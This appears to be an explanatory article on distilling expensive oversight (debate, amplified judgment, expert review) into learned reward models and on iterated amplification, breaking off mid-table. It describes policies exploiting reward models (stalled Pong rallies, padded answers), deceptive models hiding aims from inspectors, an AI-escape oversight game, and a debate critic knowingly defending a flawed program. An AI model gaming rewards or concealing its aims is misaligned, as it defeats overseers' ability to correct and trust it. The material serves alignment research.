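# Distilling expensive oversight into a learned reward model

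## Why expensive oversight needs a cheaper stand-in

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an overseer would judge an AI system's output. The overseer might be a subject expert, a judge who reads a debate, a person working with AI help, or a stronger model that stands in for one of these. Developers build reward models because having the overseer judge every output in training would cost far more than they can afford. So they collect a limited number of careful judgments (oversight labels), train the reward model to reproduce them, and use it to score the remaining outputs.

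### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It receives a batch of prompts and writes several answers, called rollouts, to each one. Each rollout then receives a score. A common method compares each score with the average for the same prompt, then adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. This adjustment is one policy update. The updated policy writes a new batch of rollouts, and the loop repeats hundreds or thousands of times. When the scores come from human judgments, usually through a reward model, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

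For some tasks, a program can score the outputs, using unit tests for code or an answer key for arithmetic, so a million scores cost little. Short stories and research plans have no such check. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) describe tasks like these, where experts can still judge the outputs well but models write them far faster than experts can read them.

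Developers also can't score one large collection of answers and reuse it forever. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on the problem, contrasts this with image classification, where one labeled dataset can train many models. Feedback on a system's own answers is specific to that system. After an update, the policy writes different answers, which need new scores.

### Debate, amplified judgment and expert review

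In a debate, two models argue for and against an answer before a judge who may know less than either of them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 this way. The debates lasted three rounds, and the judge could question either debater between speeches. Judges were right 63.2% of the time before the debate and 70.1% after it. Each session took about 11 minutes because the judge had to read both sides, think of questions and wait for replies.

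Labels from expensive oversight accumulate slowly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had humans debate questions about stories that the judge had not read. Judges reached 84% accuracy, against 74% when they heard only a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Nineteen participants took from February to August 2023 to complete 413 sessions, only 154 of which were debates between humans. A newer experiment, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), still allowed 15 minutes per participant for a practice round and one main debate. The extra effort does not always produce better labels. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker AI judges label stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems, and adding a critic improved the labels in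 three of five model pairings.

Amplification makes an overseer more capable by adding time, tools or copies of a model to consult. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which solutions to easier subproblems build up the training signal for harder ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried a simple form of amplification at Google DeepMind. An AI assistant searched the web for evidence about a single AI-written sentence, and a person used that evidence to decide whether the sentence was accurate. People completed 14.8 ratings an hour, or about one every four minutes. Individual raters made enough mistakes that the researchers collected about six ratings per sentence and took the majority, so each final verdict took roughly 26 minutes of human time, and a typical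 rollout has many sentences to check.

In expert review, the simplest of these methods, a specialist inspects the work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, people in the relevant occupation ranked unlabeled pieces of work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first review of a given task averaged 109 minutes, worth about $86 at median wages. Some outputs would take far longer to review. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI-written contract several thousand pages long, where judging even one output would cost too much.

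### What it would cost to judge everything

Suppose a training run makes 1,000 policy updates, each from 1,024 rollouts, and an expert spends 30 minutes labeling each rollout. Labeling all 1,024,000 rollouts would take 512,000 hours, or 256 years for one expert working 2,000 hours a year. The same expert could label 5,000 rollouts in 2,500 hours, or about fifteen months.

The batch size is realistic. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) trained on 128 prompts with eight rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts per update, although the policies it used were taken between 320 and 500 updates into training. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) includes runs of 1,000 updates with 4,096 rollouts each, which require about four million scores. Some tasks need fewer scores. Ye and Benton got strong gains from about 100,000 scored samples when they trained models directly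 on an expert's scores for short stories and research plans. Scoring those samples at half an hour each would still take 50,000 hours, and the experiment was possible only because a frontier language model played the expert.

The 30-minute figure matters more than the batch size because real verdict times vary so widely. The table applies the measured times to the same hypothetical run.

| Verdict | Minutes each | Hours for 1,024,000 | Hours for 5,000 |
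|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with a human judge (Rahman and colleagues) | 11 | 188,000 | 920 |
| Assisted check of one sentence, six ratings (Jain and colleagues) | 26 | 444,000 | 2,170 |
| Working assumption | 30 | 512,000 | 2,500 |
| First expert review of a task (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 109 | 1,860,000 | 9,080 |

The expert reviews in the last row would cost about $88 million for the whole run and $430,000 for the 5,000 labels.

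One way to reduce the human work is to send people only the hard cases. In a study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater handled the sentences on which it was confident, and people settled the other 280 of the 1,918. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater alone. But settling the same share of a million rollouts, at 26 minutes each, would still take people around 65,000 hours. The AI rater also needs a lot of computation, since it researched every sentence 50 times before giving a verdict.

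Hiring more people does not solve the problem, because the updates have to happen in order. The policy cannot generate its second batch until the first has been scored. Even with 100 experts, each update in the example would take a little over five hours, and the run would last about 640 eight-hour days. Developers tend to collect human labels in advance. Elasky and colleagues point out that this delays training and leaves the labels increasingly off-policy, meaning that they describe the outputs of an earlier model instead of the one being trained.

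A strong AI judge can replace the person, but it is still expensive and often wrong on hard cases. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges on whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks. On the hardest cases, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, and one pass through the test set cost about $100. The best judge that cost under $3 per pass was right 57.0% of the time. A training run makes millions of such calls, which makes the good judges too expensive, and the project went on to train its own cheaper reward model. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), scoring 32,768 samples per update for 300 updates with a Gemini model that searches the web would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone. The paper's own reward pipeline did the scoring for about $3,800 of computing time.

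### Paying once

The general remedy is amortization, which means buying expensive judgments once as training data, then using a reward model's cheap predictions for later judgments. Let *R* be the number of rollouts in a run, *L* the number of labels bought, *c* the cost of one verdict from the overseer and *m* the cost of one prediction from the reward model. Having the overseer judge every rollout costs *R* × *c*. Amortization costs *L* × *c* + *R* × *m*, plus the cost of training the reward model. When *m* is tiny, amortization cuts the cost by a factor of roughly *R* / *L*, which is about 205 in the example. That factor does not depend on how slow the overseer is, so a laboratory that can afford 5,000 labels can in principle choose a very careful overseer.

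The modern form of this practice dates to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues, then at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Others had learned rewards from human feedback before, mostly on much simpler problems. These policies needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one could watch all of it, so three processes ran in parallel. In the first, the policy acted, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained it to earn a high reward as predicted by a reward model. In the second, the system picked pairs of short clips of the policy's behavior and sent them to a person, who marked the better clip in each pair. The third kept refitting the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

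People compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per comparison. They made 5,500 comparisons for the Atari games. Each comparison covered two clips of 25 time steps, so people judged 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million in a training run. This is the basis of the paper's often-repeated figure of less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, a policy trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed. Training on human comparisons beat training on the true reward in one driving game, but in Q\*bert the policy never learned to clear the first level. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a task that had no true reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of someone's time.

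Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward cut the interaction required from people by about a thousandfold. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, so they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further. That conclusion doesn't hold for expensive oversight. A 109-minute expert review takes more than a thousand times as long as a five-second comparison of clips, which cancels the saving and makes the number of labels matter again.

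### What can go wrong with the stand-in

The 2017 experiments also showed how a learned reward model typically fails. In one test, the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, and the reward model captured only part of what made for good play. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

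Over-optimization is the stage of training when the reward model's score keeps rising but the overseer's rating of the outputs falls. Ye and Benton saw this in language models when they replaced their expert grader with a weaker model: the expert's scores improved at first, then declined within a few hundred updates. They stopped at that point, collected new labels on the policy's current outputs, updated the reward model and resumed training. Another option is to skip the learned reward model and keep the oversight running during training, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where live debate kept the judge robust.

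Whether amortization is worthwhile therefore depends on several factors that the cost calculation omits, including how much of the overseer's judgment it preserves. The GDPval project trained an automated grader on its task, and the grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Despite this small gap, Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

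It is also unclear whether a smaller judge can match a stronger one. A reward model that takes less compute to run will often be less capable than the overseer it imitates, and may be no more capable than the policy it scores. Ye and Benton built their reward model from the same model as the policy.

The 5,000 labels in the example were an assumption. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the savings over direct expert scoring ranged from threefold to fiftyfold, but the fiftyfold saving came with only about a third of the possible improvement.

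The hardest question may be what the reward model learns in place of the overseer's reasons, since a verdict records only which answer won. Google DeepMind's report notes that reward models tend to favor longer answers, possibly because people reward informative answers, which happen to be long. A policy trained on such a reward model can raise its score by padding its answers.

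## The distillation step in iterated amplification

A reward model is one product of distillation, in which a fast model learns to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. Iterated amplification repeats this step. After each distillation, the new model helps the overseer produce better training data for the next distillation. If this works, oversight improves along with the models it supervises. But anything lost in one distillation may also be missing from the next.

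### How a round works

The scheme starts with a person, H, and a model, X. When a question is too hard for H alone, H asks copies of X smaller questions that would help, then combines their answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano et al.) denotes this composite of H and the copies Amplify^H(X). The composite is slow, but its answers should be better than X's own. Distillation trains X to give the composite's answer directly, without the intermediate questions. The improved X then replaces the old copies, which improves the composite, and X trains on the composite's new answers.

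One of the paper's test problems shows how X learns to answer harder questions over time. A permutation is a rule that sends each of 64 items to a new position, and the task is to say where an item ends up after the rule is applied *k* times. H can look up a single step. For *k* = 13, H asks X where the item will be after six steps, asks where six more would take it from there, and looks up the thirteenth. Early in training, X's replies are random, so H can manage only two or three steps, using lookups alone. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them to reach seven steps, then 15, 31 and finally 63. X eventually answers all of these questions directly, generally by some procedure of its own, since training never requires it to copy H's halving method.

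H doesn't have to be an efficient manager. If ten copies of X working together do even slightly better than one, the difference gives X something to learn from.

If distillation were perfect, the process would settle where X and Amplify^H(X) gave the same answers. Christiano calls that limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that reaching this limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Any real system falls short of it by an amount that depends partly on the quality of each distillation.

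### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compares iterated amplification to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. The program learns a function *p* that predicts which move it will eventually choose from the current position, and a function *v* that predicts who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by *p* and *v*. The search tends to find better moves than *p* would pick alone, so *p* is trained to predict the search's choice. A better *p* makes the search stronger, which gives *p* a better training target.

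Here *p* corresponds to X and the search to Amplify^H(X). In both systems, a fast predictor learns to predict the output of a slow process that uses the predictor.

The two differ in how they correct mistakes. Every game of Go has a winner, even if both sides play badly, so *v* always has true results to learn from. Amplification has no such outside check, because what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits up questions and combines the replies. A commenter on Christiano's post raised this difference, and a respondent agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the motivation for the experiments that followed in 2018.

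### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether X could learn reliably from a composite that contained X. Consulting H on every training question would have cost too much, so they trained a second model, H', to predict H's decisions and take over most of H's work. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. H answered a sample of questions with help from X, and the system recorded every subquestion, reply and final answer.
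2. H' trained on these records to predict the subquestions H would ask and the final answers H would give.
3. H' took H's place and worked with X to answer many more questions.
4. X trained to give the answers that H' and X had produced together.

H' has an easier task than X because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies. But it needs continual retraining, because X's replies change as X improves, and H' must predict how H would respond to the new ones. A reward model has the same problem when the policy it scores changes.

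The researchers tried the scheme on five toy problems. The table gives a simplified version of how H approached each one.

| Task | What X must answer | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item lands after *k* steps | Ask for half the steps, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of one of 64 linked variables | Look up its definition, then ask for the values it uses | 6,000 |
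| Union find | The label of the tree that contains a given point | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route, then ask from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

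"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" compares iterated amplification with training models directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification was at worst modestly slower to learn the same tasks and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed H far less often because H' and X generated most of the training answers themselves. Amortization with a reward model similarly uses extra computation to reduce the need for expensive oversight.

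In these experiments, H was a hand-coded algorithm that could always split the question, not a person. OpenAI said when it announced the work that a human would introduce complications and that it planned to use people later. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments don't show whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into parts, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which they would do it. They also chose question sets that already covered the subquestions H would need, which designers of a realistic system would have to arrange for themselves. They expected realistic tasks to require many more calls to H, since predicting a person's decisions might take a high-quality language model. Such models were scarce in 2018 and are common now, so that obstacle has shrunk, but their availability doesn't settle whether people can supply good decompositions.

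### Answers, decisions and rewards

The scheme can distill three things, and only the third gives a reward model. X can learn to imitate the composite overseer's answers. H' can learn to imitate H's decisions about which questions to ask and what to conclude from the replies. The scheme can also learn a reward function from the composite's judgments, then train X to maximize it. The 2018 paper trained models on answers and decisions, but it says many important applications would probably use a learned reward instead.

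Christiano has also leaned toward rewards elsewhere. In ALBA, an earlier version of the proposal, a person trained a reward for a limited agent, and an amplified version of that agent then oversaw a more capable one. ALBA relied on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the overseer scores only some of what the agent does. In the discussion of *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), Christiano writes that reinforcement learning is usually the intended distillation method.

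The choice changes what the composite does during training. Under imitation, it answers a question *Q*, and X learns to make that answer more likely. Under reinforcement learning, X proposes its own answer *a*, and the composite takes on a different question: how good is *a* as an answer to *Q*? Training then adjusts X's weights along

*r*(*a*) × ∇ log *p*(*a*)

where *r*(*a*) is the composite's score, *p*(*a*) is the probability that X gives to the answer, and ∇ log *p*(*a*) is the direction that raises that probability fastest. High-scoring answers therefore get a larger push than low-scoring ones.

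William_S argued that, with perfect distillation and unlimited computation, imitating the composite and maximizing its approval would both lead to the answer it rates highest. Commenters Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected that this version of "imitation" was really a search for the best-scoring answer. Ordinary imitation would copy the answers the composite actually gives. This difference affects safety if the composite deliberately considers only a few options because unusual answers might be dangerous. A model that imitates it will inherit this caution, but one that maximizes its approval will not. William_S replied that a person inside the composite could also choose to search every possible answer, and that it might be hard to rule this out without making the system less capable.

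Imitation can learn faster when good human examples are available, because X doesn't have to discover good answers by trial and error. Reinforcement learning can do better when the examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly.

But it needs a score for every answer X tries. A reward model could supply those scores, standing in for the composite's judgments just as H' stands in for H's decisions.

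### Reward models with and without the loop

Ordinary reward-model training contains most of one round of iterated amplification. A person with an AI assistant, or a judge listening to a debate, is an amplified overseer, and the reward model distills their verdicts. But if the policy trained on that reward model never helps the overseer judge later outputs, amplification ends after that round. In the full scheme, the overseer stays ahead of the model being trained because it uses that model's help. A separate overseer doesn't get this boost, so a policy that keeps improving may catch up with it.

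Buying more labels doesn't amount to another round of amplification. Ye and Benton's fresh labels updated their reward model, but the expert grader was no more capable than before. Another round would require the trained policy to make the grader better, for instance by finding flaws the grader would otherwise miss.

In recursive reward modeling, described in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the first agent, A1, learns from a reward model of the user's unaided judgments. A1 then helps the user judge the work of a second agent, A2. These assisted judgments train a new reward model, which is used to train A2, and A2 can then help the user judge A3.

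The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the spelling and comment on the characters and prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can use an ordinary reward model to train an assistant for it. Similarly, an agent that writes research papers could have a reviewer trained to check that the experiments were sound and the results accurately reported.

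Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of imitation. The helper's task also differs from the 2018 experiments, where X learned to answer questions and also served as the helper. In recursive reward modeling, the helper learns to assist with evaluation, a different task from the one the next agent performs. The user only judges results and doesn't have to demonstrate how to reason. Leike and colleagues thought that imitating an expert's reasoning might produce systems that are easier to interpret and trust, but that these might not be economically competitive.

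The approach depends on outputs being easier to evaluate than to produce. That often seems right, but Leike and colleagues point out that it can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may take as much work as finding it. They think requiring an explanation makes evaluation easier than production again, since explanations are usually easier to judge than to produce.

The assistants must also cover everything the user cares about. If none of them checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, the verdicts may contain no information about endings, and the novelist agent can write any ending as long as the rest scores well. Leike and colleagues suggest training another agent to look for what the evaluation has left out. That would help, but this agent can miss things too.

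### How losses could accumulate

Leike and colleagues also leave open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next. In the simplest model, each distillation preserves a fixed share *f* of the overseer's judgment and nothing later restores the rest, so the share left after *n* rounds is *f*^*n*. Keeping 95% in each of ten rounds would leave about 60%. Finishing ten rounds with 95% would require keeping about 99.5% in each.

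Losses can grow even faster when each answer depends on several earlier ones. In the permutation task, H needs two correct replies from X to answer a question at the next level, and a wrong intermediate position gives a wrong final answer unless a later mistake cancels it. Suppose X reproduces what it learns at each level with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent. X would then be right 99% of the time at the first level, but only 97% at the second (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), and 93%, 86% and 73% at the next three.

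The measured losses were much smaller. Christiano and colleagues report that the composite was only slightly less accurate at each new level than X was at the level below. This is probably because X kept training on short questions while it learned longer ones, so early mistakes didn't become permanent.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models a related process, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one that becomes the overseer in the next step. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. The paper calculates each chance from Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another.

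Their formula shows that adding rounds makes each step easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose an overseer has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent but must eventually oversee a system 500 points more capable. If each point of general capability adds one point of skill at the task, a single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two smaller steps, each succeeds 43% of the time, for 18% overall. With three, each succeeds 55% of the time, but the overall rate falls to 16%.

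Engels and colleagues then applied the theory to four games they had tested with language models. With a capability gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three, which involved deception, hidden flaws in code and an AI trying to escape. These figures measure how often the overseer wins, and don't include any loss from distillation. They also count the whole process as a failure if any step fails.

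### When losses need not multiply

A failed step doesn't always ruin the process, because an overseer can check its helpers' answers. In the shortest-path task, H considers two candidates for the first point on a route, checks that each is next to the starting point, and picks the one that seems closer to the goal. When the replies contradict each other, H can return a question mark instead of an answer. A mistake by X may therefore never reach the training data. H can also look up basic facts about the network and always gets them right, so each round adds some correct information that didn't come from X.

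If an old reward model supplies the labels for a new one, the new model is trained directly on the old one's errors. Fresh human judgment could limit this problem. If a person gives each new verdict and can ignore bad advice, the old model's errors affect only the help that person receives.

Distillation can remove some of an overseer's mistakes. If the mistakes are random, a model trained on many labels can learn the overall pattern without learning them. Consistent mistakes look like part of the pattern, so the model learns them too, and more labels of the same kind reinforce them.

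Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, offer some evidence on repeated imitation. They gave a language model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. With enough examples, the mystical tone persisted for at least 20 rounds. If each round had kept only 95% of it, about 36% would have remained after 20.

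Small datasets gave erratic results. In one setup the optimism trait grew when the researchers began with 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing by the sixth round when they began with 26. The trait grew in only 12 of the 270 runs that trained on free-form documents.

Preference training was more likely to cause drift. Each round taught the model to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's. When the weights carried over from one round to the next, the trait could grow to an extreme. This mostly stopped when every round restarted from the original model. Developers of an iterated scheme might limit drift by restarting, though each round would then need more training.

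These experiments had no overseer and tracked traits that are probably easier to pass on than an expert's careful judgment. They are evidence against a fixed loss in every round, but they don't show what a real amplification scheme would lose.

A single round of flawed data can also do a lot of damage. In *CycleDistill* (2025), where translation models trained repeatedly on their own translations, such a round could lower scores by 30 to 40 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, and the damage compounded in later rounds. Training on accurate data largely repaired it, but someone had to notice the problem first. Errors are easier to notice in translation, where reference texts exist, than in tasks that need an amplified overseer.

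### Whether alignment survives distillation

An accurate model can still have the wrong aims, so low error rates alone would not make the scheme safe. Christiano's hope rests on reasoning similar to a proof by induction. The process starts with an agent that is trying to do what people want. If amplification makes it more capable without changing that, and distillation produces a faster agent with the same aims, then repeating the two steps should give a very capable agent that is still aligned. The overseer should also be smarter than the model it is training, which would help it notice problems. In 2017 Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually work for advanced reinforcement learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%", according to a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*.

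The same commenter considered safe distillation the hardest part of the scheme. Training rewards a model for giving the right outputs but doesn't directly determine why it gives them. A model might match the overseer on every training question while pursuing a different goal that affects its behavior only in new situations. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, but real models are approximations, and a model with a small average error can still make a large error where it matters.

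Hubinger considers having the composite inspect X for deception each time X gets a new target to imitate. The composite would be at least as strong as anything X had learned to copy. But X might still become stronger than its targets by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and a deceptive model might hide its intentions even from a stronger inspector. Hubinger also proposes adding the composite's assessment to training, so that X learns both to imitate and to look less likely to cause a catastrophe. This catches problems earlier, but it also trains X to satisfy the assessment by whatever means work.

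A model trained on a reward may learn to exploit it. In the discussion of William_S's post, Wei Dai argued that a long enough training run will eventually produce a bad answer that the composite rates highly, and that reinforcement learning will then make that answer more common. William_S agreed, and thought that imitation had the same weakness. Two possible defenses are to have the composite examine each new answer more thoroughly as training goes on, and to reject many good answers in order to keep out the bad ones. William_S described both as unproven hopes. A learned reward model makes the problem harder, because X can exploit the reward model's mistakes in addition to the composite's.

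Critics have questioned the induction because well-meaning people can each do a small part of a task without anyone understanding what the whole group is doing, so a group of aligned agents may not be aligned as a whole. A related objection to ALBA is that an agent may seem aligned only because it can't yet do much, and making it more capable can expose existing flaws in its aims. If so, there may be no fixed property called alignment for each round to pass on.

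Safe distillation might also make development take too long. The commenter on Christiano's 2017 post estimated how much longer it would take to build a highly capable system if distillation could use only supervised learning that people had made safe. They gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long as it would without safety restrictions, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long.

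In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano remains relatively optimistic about the approach, and about using verification, interpretability and adversarial training to keep a model pursuing its intended aims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thinks Christiano's proposals only obscure the core difficulties. Christiano isn't yet convinced that there is a deep core difficulty, but says he could change his mind depending on whether AI systems become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight.

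## How an expensive verdict becomes training data for a reward model

A reward model learns from whatever record of a debate or review its developers keep. A formula called a loss turns each record into a change in the model's weights.

### From a transcript to a stored label

Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a source of reward labels and published several of their debates in full. In one, the task was to write a program that takes whole numbers *n* and *s* and builds a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or answers "No" if that is impossible. The proposer, a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, wrote a program that rejected any *s* smaller than *n*. This check is too weak because the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1.

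A second copy of the model served as critic and began by endorsing the program. While preparing its speech, it worked out the correct minimum and saw that the program might fail. But its instructions were to keep defending its position, so it argued that the program was sound. The judge, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program answered "Yes" and built a tree with a total of 5. The judge ruled against both the program and the critic's endorsement, with 95% confidence in each verdict. The same judge had accepted the program without the debate, but the program passed only four of ten hidden tests, so the later verdict against it was right.

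To train a reward model on this debate, a developer might store just the problem, the program and the verdict "incorrect". That record would omit the failing input and the critic's odd behavior. According to the paper's commentary, the critic argued from the correct minimum, although its official position was that the program worked.

Elasky and colleagues did not train a reward model on the verdicts. The next steps are standard practice, illustrated here with their example.

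### How a label changes the model

Most reward models that output a single number start as ordinary language models. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that converts the model's final internal state into a score, *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer.

When the overseer has marked an answer right or wrong, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

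*L* = −[*v* log *p* + (1 − *v*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *v* is 1 if the overseer accepted the answer and 0 if not, and *p* is the reward model's estimate of the chance of acceptance. The model computes *p* by applying the sigmoid function, σ(*r*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*r*), to its score *r*, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the tree program a *p* of 0.70. The verdict was "incorrect", so the loss is −log 0.30, or 1.20. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is *p* − *v* = 0.70, and training lowers the score in proportion to this slope. A developer who stored the judge's confidence would set *v* to 0.05 instead of 0, which would reduce the slope to 0.65.

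When the overseer has compared two answers to the same prompt, the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry loss, named after a 1952 model of paired comparisons. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives it for a single pair:

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*ʷ) − *r*(*x*, *y*ˡ))

The preferred answer is *y*ʷ and the rejected one is *y*ˡ. The model estimates the chance that the overseer would prefer *y*ʷ by subtracting the score of *y*ˡ from the score of *y*ʷ and taking the sigmoid of the difference.

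To illustrate one update, suppose the last layer takes only two numbers from each answer (a real model takes thousands) and multiplies them by weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The numbers are 2 and 1 for the preferred answer, and 1 and 3 for the rejected answer.

1. The scores are 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 for the rejected one, so the model has them in the wrong order.
2. The gap is −0.5, and σ(−0.5) = 0.378. The loss is −log 0.378 = 0.97.
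3. Each weight changes by the learning rate, times 1 − 0.378, times the difference between the two answers on that number. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises to 0.162 and the second falls to 0.176.
4. The new scores are 0.50 and 0.69. The model now gives the overseer's choice a 45% chance instead of 38%, and the loss has dropped to 0.79.

The loss fell because the gap between the two scores narrowed, even though the preferred answer's score didn't change. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on that gap, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. This doesn't matter in a training loop that compares rollouts with others for the same prompt, but it means that a score of 3 doesn't by itself show that an answer is good.

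The same loss accepts probabilities as targets. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, the target can be 0.70 instead of 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimizing the loss moves the model's win probabilities toward the win rates in the data.

For numerical scores, developers can use squared error, (*r*(*x*, *y*) − *g*)², where *g* is the overseer's grade. If an expert gives a research plan 7 out of 10 and the model predicts 5.5, the loss is 2.25. If two experts give the same plan 4 and 8, the prediction with the lowest total loss is their average, 6.

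A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and it can learn from an overseer's written reasoning through the ordinary language-model loss:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*z*ₜ | *x*, *y*, *z*₁ … *z*ₜ₋₁)

Here *z*ₜ is the *t*-th token (a word or piece of a word) in the overseer's critique and verdict, and the sum runs over all of them. If a critique has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict accounts for one of the 301 terms. A model can therefore get a low loss by writing like the overseer while still picking the wrong answer.

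In *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training only to imitate 12,000 human critiques lowered one model's average over seven reward-model benchmarks from 62.9 to 61.4 and raised another's from 63.1 to 65.2. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the reward model writes its own critiques and earns a reward when its verdict matches the overseer's.

### Does debate produce better labels?

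None of these losses measures label quality. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer with no critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers.

The main measure was macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted). Macro-F1 averages the F1 for accepting correct answers and the F1 for rejecting incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly even if most answers are correct. The last column below gives the wrong answers the judge accepted as a share of all its verdicts.

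| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Wrong answers accepted: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

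The first gain depends partly on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points, so the gains on the three successful pairings ranged from about 7 to 16 points. False positives on these pairings fell by 7.3 to 10 points. For reward modeling, this is more useful than a drop in false negatives, because a false positive trains the reward model to favor bad work, while a false negative only withholds reward from good work.

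Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge mostly didn't check. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had checked for itself in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% under debate. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when *n* = 0, but the judge invented a line of code that would have handled this case and accepted the program with 99% confidence. These two conditions are a plausible explanation for when debate helped, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

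Rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening. Leaving out the rebuttals therefore makes labels considerably less work to produce.

| Debaters / judge | Judge sees the answer only | With the critic's opening | With the full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
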